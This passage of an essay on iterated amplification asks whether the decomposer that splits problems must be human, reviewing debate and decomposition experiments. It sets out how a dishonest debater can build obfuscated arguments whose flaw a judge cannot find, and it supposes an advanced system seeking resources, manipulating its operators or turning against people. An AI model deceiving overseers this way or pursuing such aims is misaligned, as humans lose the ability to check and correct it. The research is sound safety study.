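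The fare depends on the number of passengers, and the number of passengers depends on the fare, so two copies can't work them out separately. An alien could discover this without knowing much about people, since it follows from the buses costing the same to run when half empty. It could then treat the fare like the ball's flight, by guessing a fare, asking how many people would pay it, working out the new fare and repeating until the numbers stop changing.

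The alien might also miss that a woman whose husband controls the household's money may never get to spend her $4, whereas he couldn't have spent her bus trips. No arithmetic would reveal this. A human decomposer might think of it because she has known a couple like that, but an alien that thinks of a household as a single unit wouldn't know to ask who controls the money.

*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls problems like this one "wicked" and contrasts them with "tame" problems, such as those in mathematics and chess. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The city's problem might be that buses are expensive, that people are poor, or that they live too far from their jobs, and each version leads to different subquestions.

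### Whether more questions would help

The alien can ask questions that apply to almost any policy. By asking "Who would be worse off?", it might learn about both the remaining passengers and the woman with the controlling husband. By asking "What happened when another city tried this?", it might learn about the rising fares. An outsider with a good list of such questions could do much better than one who asks only about costs, and wouldn't need to know in advance which facts matter.

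But each answer can lead to more questions. If each leads to five, there are 625 by the fourth round, and somebody has to decide which ones to pursue. Rittel and Webber say that wicked problems have no stopping rule, meaning that a planner can't tell from the problem itself when to stop. A human could choose for the alien, but as with the choir, choosing what is relevant is much of the work of decomposing the problem.

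The alien also can't learn from more facts how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. If 1,500 people are happier with cash and 3,500 are paying more to get to work, the alien still has to decide whether the change is worth it, or ask the city to decide. Rittel and Webber argue that there is no objective definition of equity, and that social policies can't be meaningfully correct or false. The second claim is probably too strong, because a policy that made everybody poorer and pleased nobody would be a mistake by almost any standard. But they are right that facts about passengers don't settle whose interests should count for more.

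The city's decision is also hard to check afterwards, whereas anyone can test a prediction about the ball by throwing it again. The city can measure fares and passenger numbers after a year, but it can't observe what would have happened if it had kept the subsidy, and by then some routes may have closed. A six-month trial in one district would help, though people who expect cheap fares to return might not change how they travel.

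### Physics arguments with a hidden flaw

Physics problems can be hard to break up even when solving them requires no knowledge of people. Elizabeth Barnes, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano found this when they tested debate using people in place of the two AI systems that argue before a human judge. Their *Debate update* (2020) describes problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

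The debaters knew a lot of physics and the judges didn't. To qualify, a judge had to correctly answer all five questions on a test of attention and critical reasoning, and get at least one easy physics question wrong. In each round, the debaters gave claims to support their answers and objected to each other's claims. The debate then moved on to one disputed claim, which the debaters broke up in the same way, and this continued until they reached something the judge could decide.

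A dishonest debater could often build an argument for a wrong answer that contained a fatal error nobody could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and that might take too long. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust such arguments.

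They also give a general recipe. Suppose F is false and a debater wants to defend it. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. Otherwise the second is, because F is false. She then uses new statements to split each claim in a similar way, and again exactly one of the resulting claims is false. After n rounds, she has 2ⁿ claims, and only one is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten at random has less than a 1% chance of finding the false one.

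In the physics debates, the statements were less artificial. The dishonest debater looked for a claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After she had done this many times, she was either defending a true claim or had collected enough false assumptions to support her answer.

An honest debater could reply that one of the steps must be wrong, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Judges can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments were long too. Some honest arguments had around 30 steps with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to favour the honest side.

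Barnes and Christiano think this happens partly because experts have knowledge that is hard to explain to others. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may rightly prefer one approach because it feels cleaner. She may justifiably be 90% confident of her answer without being able to write an argument a layperson could check. Barnes later told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that debate is much better at extracting step-by-step reasoning than rules of thumb learned from data.

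This is much like Wei Dai's point about translators, applied to physics. Similarly, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, says in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that amplification would fall short if hard tasks need flashes of insight that trees of humans can't reproduce. So physics can require unwritten knowledge too, but that knowledge is about physics, and an alien could have as much of it as a person.

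A well-intentioned decomposer wouldn't build an obfuscated argument on purpose, so such arguments are less worrying for amplification than for debate. But it might build one by accident. In a comment, Barnes said that the equivalent in amplification is a breakdown that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a breakdown can look just like a good one unless somebody expands the whole tree of questions.

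The evidence is limited. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing, and she and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also studied only physics, so their results don't show that social problems would have been any easier.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

One response is to stop requiring the honest side to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate with two different roles:

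- Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
- Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
- Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
- They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, nine of them true, and neither player knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does this again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

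Bob can also be dishonest. If Alice's claim is true and he gives it a low probability, he must either keep giving low probabilities until the human judgment exposes him, or start telling the truth partway down. If he starts telling the truth, his new estimates won't fit his earlier one, and Alice earns a reward for pointing out the difference. The rewards grow each round so that catching him late makes up for what she lost earlier.

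For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, two assumptions have to hold. She has to be able to answer all the subquestions in her own breakdown correctly, and the breakdown has to be stable. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that this changes the combined answer must satisfy

P(combined answer changes) ≤ ρε

for some fairly small number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To remove the majority, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies. If the critic chooses that quarter at random, ε is 1/4 for each favourable study and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, an error in one random step makes ε only 1/100 but ruins the proof, so ρ is 100.

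By this measure, a long derivation in theoretical physics could be more fragile than a social claim supported by many sources. For example, ticket sales, surveys and the experience of other cities might support the claim that fewer people would take the bus. But the city's decision may still be fragile if it depends on a single fact about who controls a household's money. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to divide problems into fragile ones, such as mathematical proofs, and stable ones, such as scientific claims based on noisy evidence. Debaters could then write the proofs in a form that a computer can check and use the new protocol for everything else.

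The protocol rejects unstable arguments. This is safe, but it means that Alice can lose even when she is right and both players know it. The results also hold on average, and don't guarantee the right outcome on every question. Bob may need far more computation than Alice, too. The bound in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so with ten subclaims the factor is about a billion. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the preprint's definition of stability.

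Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She doesn't believe the protocol solves the examples that she and Christiano started with. She acknowledged that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

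### Better at weapons than at peace

Wentworth thinks people are bad at splitting up problems, but he said he would be much more optimistic about mathematics than about "anything touching the real world". This is compatible with one wrong step invalidating a proof, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof and find the one that fails. He counted assembly lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products among the practical problems that split well.

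If some subjects break up more easily than others, amplification will make a system better at those subjects than at the rest. Wei Dai has worried about this unevenness, and Chi Nguyen's example is that designing weapons may break up more easily than keeping the peace. Engineers can give a missile's engine and guidance system to different teams, then test the missile by firing it. A diplomat has to guess how a rival government will interpret a troop movement, and may never learn whether a different message would have prevented a war.

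A decomposer could therefore want peace and still help produce a system that is much more useful for fighting than for making peace. Using aliens who know little about people would probably make the imbalance worse. A decomposer that understands people might reduce it, but it couldn't rerun a war to see which message would have worked.

### Whether physics systems are easier to oversee

Garrabrant also has a reason for preferring physics that doesn't depend on how easily its problems split. He thinks a very capable system might be much easier to align if it works on physics and doesn't model people. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in their 2019 essay that human models are dangerous. By 2021, Garrabrant thought the strongest argument was about oversight, and said the essay had left it out.

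Garrabrant saw no hope of distinguishing a system's honest thinking about people from planning to manipulate them, and this worried him more than the chance that the system would suddenly switch from one to the other. Developers can avoid this problem by forbidding all thinking about people. They then only have to check that the system is thinking about physics and not about people.

He thought it was possible that developers could train such a system, and that it would be powerful enough to matter and safer than the alternatives. He considered this likely enough to deserve a lot more attention, though he didn't claim that all of it was likely. He imagined using the system, for example, to invent a way to scan brains, which might eventually let people run something close to a literal HCH.

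An audience member asked how anyone could build a system like this when developers train models on data such as every video on YouTube. Garrabrant pointed to programs that learn Go without modelling people, and thought similar methods might work for mathematics or simulated physics. His answer doesn't help developers who start with an ordinary language model, because it has already learned a great deal about people.

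Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on the source of its feedback. On this view, developers could use humans in iterated amplification and still train a physics system that models people very little, while a marketing system would have to model people extensively however they trained it.

Garrabrant answered that human oversight brings in information about people on any task. Shah accepted this for physics and said he hadn't appreciated the point before the conversation. He gave made-up figures in which process-level feedback increased the information tenfold in physics and by 1% in marketing.

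Even with those numbers, the physics system could end up knowing much less about people than the marketing system. If the physics task alone involved 1 unit of information about people and the marketing task involved 10,000, process-level feedback would bring the totals to 10 and 10,100. Shah's point about the task would still be mostly right. But Garrabrant wants developers to be able to forbid thinking about people altogether, and for that purpose the increase from 1 to 10 in physics might matter more than the extra 100 units in marketing.

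Shah was also less optimistic about physics systems that are much smarter than people. He thought a somewhat superhuman system would mostly be unable to trick humans if it didn't know about them. A far more intelligent system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly and turn against them. With iterated amplification, developers could at least hope they had taught the system to try to help. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on a physics system forever, because at some point human values have to shape the future.

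Another audience member pointed out that a system that understood agents in general might try to manipulate whoever was running it, even without knowing about humans in particular. Garrabrant said that a system thinking about agents was already scary, though less so than one thinking about humans, and he wasn't sure whether a powerful system could avoid thinking about agents.

By the end, both men thought that an approach without human models would probably fail. Shah guessed that iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work, and he wouldn't put resources into the alternative. But he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both approaches because they carry different risks. If aliens broke up the problems instead of humans, but humans still judged how the system reached its answers,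 it wouldn't be the system he wanted.

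## What experiments with human and machine decomposers have shown

Researchers have tested fixed programs, people and language models as decomposers, though nobody can test Garrabrant's aliens. They mostly chose tasks with answers they could check, so their results show much more about how well a decomposer splits problems than about whether it means well. Fixed programs are a good place to start because they only follow rules, with no intentions and no understanding of people.

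### Five puzzles and a script

For their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues wrote a script that could split five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to find the shortest route between two points in a network. In another, it had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle.

Suppose a machine always shuffles 64 cards in the same way, and the question is where the top card will be after 13 shuffles. The script would split this into three subquestions:

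- Where is the top card after 6 shuffles?
- Where does a card in that position end up after 6 more?
- Where does one more shuffle put it?

The model answers the first two, and the script looks up the third. Splitting all the way down to single shuffles would take 13 lookups, so splitting alone saves no work. It helps because the model learns to answer each smaller question in one step. Once the model can skip ahead 6 shuffles, skipping ahead 13 takes three steps, and after more training it takes one.

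Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning from correct answers, which needed tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the script had to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 splits, depending on the puzzle, and the model learned almost as quickly. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own answers to train on. If a person had to supply the examples at one a minute, 24,000 would take 400 hours, while ten million would take more than 80 years of full-time work.

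The script for shortest routes shows how much thought can go into a split. To find the first step of a route, it queries the model with that same question, then gets a second candidate, sometimes by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both are possible, it queries the model for which is closer to the destination and returns that one. A lazy Hugh who only passes on his question unchanged learns nothing, but this script can still improve the answer a little because it also compares two candidates.

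The experiments show that a decomposer can do its job without good intentions or any knowledge of people if a programmer has already worked out how to split the task. Christiano and colleagues say their results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary of the same work, describes what a human decomposer would have to do. A person defending a computer network, for example, might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The third question is the easiest to forget and probably the hardest to answer. None of the five puzzles tested whether a decomposer would think of such a question.

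### Where to cut a novel

Three years later, OpenAI tried a more realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them fiction. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each section. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until only one summary was left. Each step was meant to make the text five to ten times shorter. At eight times shorter per step, a 100,000-word novel would shrink to 12,500 words, then about 1,560, then about 195.

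A program decided where to split each book. Human labellers determined what counted as a good summary by writing examples and choosing the better of two summaries written by the model. In the standard design, H does both jobs. Wu and colleagues estimate that each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much if the labellers had needed to read the whole book.

To test the model, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and wrote their own summaries. They then rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. The labellers sometimes gave human summaries these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and often read like lists of events.

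Some of the mistakes came from splitting the books into sections. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand in a dance. The model reported a marriage proposal because it hadn't seen the rest of the chapter, which makes his meaning clear. The labellers might not have caught this, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had seen. Wu and colleagues also describe stories in which resentment builds through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the resentment may never reach the summary of the book.

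Wu and colleagues also found that randomly varying where the program split a novel significantly changed the final summary. Giving the model its summaries of earlier sections as context helped, and they think a learned way of splitting might solve some of the remaining problems. A human decomposer could probably do better than random cuts by keeping a scene such as a dance in one piece, but she would have to read the novel first, which the splitting was meant to avoid.

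This experiment supports a modest version of Garrabrant's claim. People can set the standard for a task about human relationships, have something that knows nothing about humans break up the task, and get a usable result, though it is noticeably worse than what a person who had read the book would write.

### Ten minutes per programmer

The earliest experiments with human decomposers came from Ought. From September to November 2018, it ran a game in which each programmer had ten minutes to work on a problem before passing the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of it. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and each would have taken one of these programmers 20 to 90 minutes alone. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

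This is weak evidence that the method fails, because the players put in only 48 hours altogether. Each problem got an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, which is no more time than a single person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced, and they report making no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

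The failures are more informative than the score. In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem. Their program still had one wrong line at the end, and each player's ten minutes weren't long enough to understand the program and find the error. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that anyone could do without understanding the original problem.

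The rules didn't require players to leave such jobs. Ought (2018) explained that the software set a strict time limit but didn't otherwise enforce decomposition. The game was therefore a better test of whether people can take over each other's unfinished work than of whether they can split up a problem. Even the successes may be weak evidence that people can split up problems, since a participant told Wentworth that one person would typically end up ignoring the notes and solving the whole problem alone.

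Rohin Shah, who is fairly optimistic about amplification, had expected poor results before anyone played. He guessed that one of the harder problems would take more than 250 hours of work, or about 1,500 turns, though he thought players might eventually develop clever strategies. If both optimists and pessimists expected the relay to go badly, its failure shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

### Judges who couldn't read the review

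Ought then moved to a harder test in 2019, asking people to split up the job of evaluating answers. It chose this task because it had found that breaking down any interesting task required enormous trees of work, and it thought that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku puzzle.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game about reviews of music albums. Two experts read a review and gave different answers to a question about it, and a judge had to choose between the answers. One of the experts was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, and could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two more answers, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way.

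Ought hoped that people would discover good strategies for splitting the questions as they tried to win. They found some tactics, but many suited only the rules of the game or the album reviews. Ought's own employees also found splitting questions difficult. In one extreme case, 22 people did 195 pieces of work over more than two months and never reached a decision on the original question.

This is evidence against the idea that people already have a skill for breaking up problems, which a model could simply copy. Ought decided that a few people would have to spend concentrated time developing strategies, and that a background in probability and logic helped. That fits Garrabrant's suspicion that ideas about how to reason well are about as useful as the way people actually reason.

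One strategy, from Paul Christiano and William Saunders, was to ask the experts which procedure to use for deciding between the answers, and then follow it. A person who does this is still the decomposer in name, but the experts do much of the splitting.

### One step at a time

For its next experiment, Ought had the experts write out their arguments in advance. One expert read a Roger Ebert film review, made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes. A second expert chose quotes that undermined each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and said how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step did.

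The experts were the decomposers here, and about half of them were arguing for something they knew was false. Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments and got these results:

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims that the judges accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 11 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
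| Single steps of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 11 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

In the last row, the judges accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Requiring every step to pass makes such rejections likely. If each sound step has a 90% chance of passing, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66% of the time.

The figures are also less impressive than they look, because Ought chose the thresholds for accepting a step after seeing the data. With two other settings it reports, the share of correct verdicts for arguments with subclaims fell to 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought adds that its results don't show whether subclaims helped more than quotes alone.

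Under one of those settings, the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges failed to notice that important evidence was missing. For example, an expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, the controversy and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims showed that the excitement was about its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotes, so they had no way to point out that this evidence was missing.

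These arguments had only four or five steps, so people would probably find it much harder to spot what an alien had left out of a whole transit plan.

Some quotes were misleading out of context. Two of them described a film's activists as "kids" and "brats", so judges could easily believe that the characters were in high school. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. Ought says that quotes like these may make a false claim seem more than 60% likely, when someone who had read the whole review would give it less than 10%. In other reviews, the evidence was spread across too many sentences to quote. One described a series of small humiliations in a woman's life that only together made the film sound good.

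Neither Ought nor Wu and colleagues tried the same method on a text about physics, so their results with reviews and novels, which are both full of people, don't show that social subjects are harder to break up than others. Barnes and Christiano had trouble with physics arguments too.

### A person's splits, a model's answers

In these experiments with people, the participants usually both chose and answered the subquestions. Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, instead wrote the subquestions and gave them to a language model to answer. They took 50 questions from each of eight collections, covering reading comprehension, arithmetic and general knowledge, and used intuition to split each one into subquestions.

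GPT-3's scores rose by about 24% on average when it answered the subquestions in order instead of the original question. The scores of RoBERTa, a much smaller model, rose by about 29% with the help of a calculator. Patel and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found that splitting the questions had corrected more than 60% of the models' errors. The models improved most at arithmetic.

A simple problem shows why arithmetic might benefit so much. Suppose Rosa had 48 stamps, gave some to her brother, and has 31 left. How many did she give away? A person might split this into three parts:

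- How many stamps did Rosa have at first? *48.*
- How many does she have now? *31.*
- Subtract the second answer from the first. *17.*

The person has already decided that this is a subtraction problem, which is most of the solution. The model only has to find two numbers in the text, and the calculator subtracts them. So part of the improvement may come from the person's understanding of the problem, and the result doesn't show that GPT-3 only needed something to break the problem up.

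Patel and colleagues tested this on three of the collections by asking GPT-3 to write the subquestions too. It often chose the wrong arithmetic operation for the last step or failed to write a coherent set of questions. They also trained a smaller model on their handwritten examples, but there were too few, and the model produced nothing meaningful. In 2022, people were clearly better than GPT-3 at splitting these questions for GPT-3 to answer.

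Splitting a question into more pieces didn't always help, because an early wrong answer could spoil the final one. Patel and colleagues also believe that subquestions should suit the model that will answer them. RoBERTa had learned to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage, so they suggest that smaller subquestions might have helped it more. They didn't test this, and RoBERTa improved even with subquestions designed for GPT-3. If they are right, knowing what its assistants can do would help a decomposer. A person has to learn that by trying the model, and so would an alien.

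### Models that split their own questions

Ought had already tried to automate splitting in 2019. It trained GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate quantities by copying how people broke them down. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for example, a person might divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Steps that didn't match may still have been good, since there may be several good ways to make the same estimate. A second system split up factual questions, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

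By 2023, a language model could do this much better with very little training in how to split. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave a model from the AI company Anthropic worked examples based on 14 questions, then tested it on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One question was whether two bands, LostAlone and Guster, had the same number of members.

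One experiment compared three ways for a model to answer a question. In the first, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them, but could see the original question and everything it had written so far. In the third, which is closest to amplification, the model wrote subquestions, answered each one separately without seeing the original question, and then used those answers to give a final answer.

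Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured both accuracy and faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes down explains its answer. To test faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. They also added misleading hints to the questions, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy changed.

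| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions answered together | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to added mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading hint | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that answering the subquestions separately lowered accuracy by about four percentage points but made the answers depend much more on the written reasoning. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to oversee a decomposer by reading its questions. However, the finding applies only to the whole system of questions and answers, because the researchers didn't distil that system into a new model.

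The misleading hints are a mild version of the attacks that Christiano hopes to keep out by using small pieces. When the model wrote subquestions but could see the hint while answering them, it lost even more accuracy than with ordinary reasoning. It lost much less when it answered each subquestion separately. This separation protects the assistants better than it protects the decomposer, because the model still saw the original question when splitting it and combining the answers, so the hint could affect either step.

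Splitting also helped with some questions more than others. Compared with showing the model examples and asking for an immediate answer, separate subquestions raised accuracy by 6 points on questions that require combining several facts, such as the one about the bands, and by 4 points on another set that suits step-by-step reasoning. The gain was less than 1 point on questions about common misconceptions, and accuracy fell by about 2 points on elementary science questions. Each set contained only 300 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but a model also has little to gain from splitting a question it can already answer.

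The model did all the splitting in the test, but people had shown it how with worked examples. They chose the 14 questions, edited the examples, and added new ones when the model went wrong, for instance when it wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original. Fourteen is far fewer than the thousands of demonstrations in the 2018 experiments, where the model started with random answers and had no language to build on. If a decomposer needs so little instruction, human time is much less of an obstacle to having people teach it, and there is less reason for people to keep doing the work themselves.

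### The contest between people and models

Patel and colleagues came closest to comparing human and machine decomposers directly. They gave GPT-3 both human decompositions and its own, and it did better with the human ones. A year later, Radhakrishnan and colleagues got good results from a different model's decompositions but didn't test human ones against them, so it's unclear whether that model was as good as a person. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so all of these results probably understate what a machine decomposer can do now.

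None of these studies gave the same open-ended social question to a human and a machine decomposer. The questions about bands, stamps and frogs have answers that somebody can look up or calculate. Summarizing books depends more on taste, but a fixed program divided the text, and no person tried to divide it better. The studies therefore provide very little evidence about whether a machine or a person would include a question about who controls the money in a household.

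The experiments provide even less evidence about intentions, because the only decomposers with bad intentions were Ought's experts, who were playing a role. Most of the studies also didn't test iterated amplification as a whole. Christiano and colleagues ran the full cycle of amplification and distillation, but with a script in place of the human. Wu and colleagues trained their model on human feedback but never trained it to summarise a whole book in one step. The experiments with relay players and Ought's judges didn't involve training a model. A decomposer's small lapses might grow over many rounds of training, which an experiment with a single round wouldn't reveal.

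Researchers could run a fairer contest on social questions by collecting real cases in which an important fact came out late, like the death of the choir singer's husband. A person and a language model would each get the original question and break it up, and the same group of people, who know all the facts, would answer both sets of subquestions. The researchers could then count how often each decomposer uncovered the important fact, without having to agree on the best advice for the choir. Both decomposers would need the same limit on the number of subquestions, because otherwise one could do well by asking hundreds.

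If a model outperformed human decomposers, that would be good evidence that the decomposer doesn't have to be human. It wouldn't show that aliens who know almost nothing about people could also break up the problems well. Testing that would require a decomposer that reasons well but has learned very little about human life, and training on ordinary text doesn't produce one.

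## What follows for the design of amplification systems

A developer doesn't have to settle whether decomposers in general must be human. She has to decide who does each part of the work for the questions her system will get. She has at least five options:

| Design | Who splits | Who supplies facts about people | Who judges the answer | What users must trust | What probably fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
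| Human decomposer | A person | The same person | The same person | Her ability and intentions, across many copies | A blind spot that every copy shares |
| Fixed script | A program | Whoever answers the leaf questions | An answer key, or the users | The programmer's understanding of the task | The first unfamiliar kind of question |
| Model imitating human decompositions | A model | The model | People, on a sample of cases | That it copies people well on new questions | Questions unlike its examples |
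| Model trained on results | A model | The model | Whatever measures the result | The measure | The measure, once the model learns to exploit it |
| Non-human decomposer with human informants | An alien or a model | The informants | The users | That it will ask about what matters | The question it never asks |

Developers can mix these designs. Hubinger suggested in his 2020 overview that the model could replace the human some of the time, and more often when it is confident. He considered the result effectively the same as using a human throughout.

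A script is good enough for the thrown-ball problem. A developer could train a model to forecast bus passenger numbers using the actual counts. Social questions whose answers can't be checked this way are harder. Garrabrant's proposal for them was the last design in the table, but he described it in only a few sentences and gave no rules for it.

### Rules for the informants

Suppose the residents of a block of 40 flats are thinking of turning their shared laundry room into bicycle storage. A non-human decomposer splits the question, and a few residents act as informants. The procedure might go like this:

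1. The decomposer writes its subquestions and explains how the answers will lead to a recommendation. It does this before it has any answers, so that it can't choose questions to suit a conclusion.
2. Copies of the model answer the questions about things, such as what a bicycle rack costs.
3. The informants answer the questions about people. Each works alone, without seeing what the decomposer expects.
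4. Each informant may add one question that seems to be missing.
5. The decomposer makes a recommendation, and the residents' association either accepts the breakdown or sends it back.

Garrabrant wanted the humans to supply only social facts. The decomposer can therefore ask how many loads people wash each week, or what they do while they wait. But it can't ask whether the room should close, because an informant would have to break up the whole problem herself to answer, and the decomposer would only pass on her conclusion.

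The fourth step relaxes this rule. Suppose the informants report 11 loads a week, all from six flats, and say that those residents could use the launderette around the corner. The decomposer would probably recommend the bicycles. But one informant knows that an elderly man who lives alone brings his washing down every Thursday, and that his neighbours would notice if he didn't. Only the fourth step lets her raise this, by adding the question "How would anyone know if he fell ill?"

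A drawback of letting informants start new lines of inquiry is that a model trained on the results will learn what people consider relevant. A developer who mainly wants to keep human modelling out of the system might drop the fourth step and accept worse advice. This doesn't seem worthwhile for social questions, since the system has to handle facts about people anyway.

How often the added questions change the recommendation also shows how much the decomposer is missing. If they change it in 30 cases out of 100, the decomposer needs them. If they change it in only one, the decomposer may be asking good questions by itself, or the informants may have stopped trying.

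### Letting the model decide when to ask

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested something close to this design. People had to make judgments such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Google's Gemini model split each judgment into subtasks and answered each subtask several times, using agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest for people to answer.

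Groups of three raters got 62.5% of the questions right without Gemini's help and 64.5% with it. But on the questions Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% without its help to 21.8% with it. Gemini was wrong on about 37% of all questions, so the raters could have corrected it on about 13 questions in every 100 without its help, but only about 8 with it. The researchers warn that they can't be sure the assistance caused these differences.

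The raters often had little to add. On a set of questions about different cultures, they mostly reviewed the work of Gemini, which had already filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar method in which GPT-5-mini passed a subtask to a person only if its stated confidence was below 0.8. On two sets of deception-detection tasks, people received 2.3% and 4.0% of the subtasks, and the method performed poorly. On a reading test, people also received almost no subtasks but still benefited, apparently because the breakdown helped them focus. So a machine's breakdown can help a human judge even if she answers none of the subtasks herself.

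These results are a problem for Hubinger's suggestion because a model can be confident and wrong. The decomposer in the block of flats, for example, would be confident that a laundry room is for doing laundry. A safer rule would send certain kinds of question to people regardless of the model's confidence, and let people add their own.

What the informants see also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. An informant should therefore see the laundry room's electricity bills, for example, but not the decomposer's guess about who uses the room.

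### Facts that depend on what matters

Some questions sound factual but require a judgment, such as "Is the laundry room well used?" Everyone may agree that the room gets 11 loads a week but disagree about whether that is a lot. The decomposer could ask the informants for the number of loads and the association how many would justify keeping the room.

Other judgments are harder to notice. The answer to "How many people would lose out?" is a number, but somebody has to decide whether to count a woman who lives elsewhere but uses the machines to wash her father's sheets, or a man who hasn't used them for a year but likes having them. An informant who answers "six" has made these decisions, perhaps without realising it. Informants who own bicycles might also give a lower number than those who use the machines.

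One test of whether part of a question belongs to the users is whether two people with the same records could reasonably answer it differently. The association may not be able to settle its part in advance, though. It might say that 20 loads a week would justify keeping the room, then change its mind after hearing about the man who comes down on Thursdays. The decomposer therefore has to be able to go back to the users as it learns more, and they will have to do some of the thinking they had hoped to hand over.

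### Human judgment as an oracle

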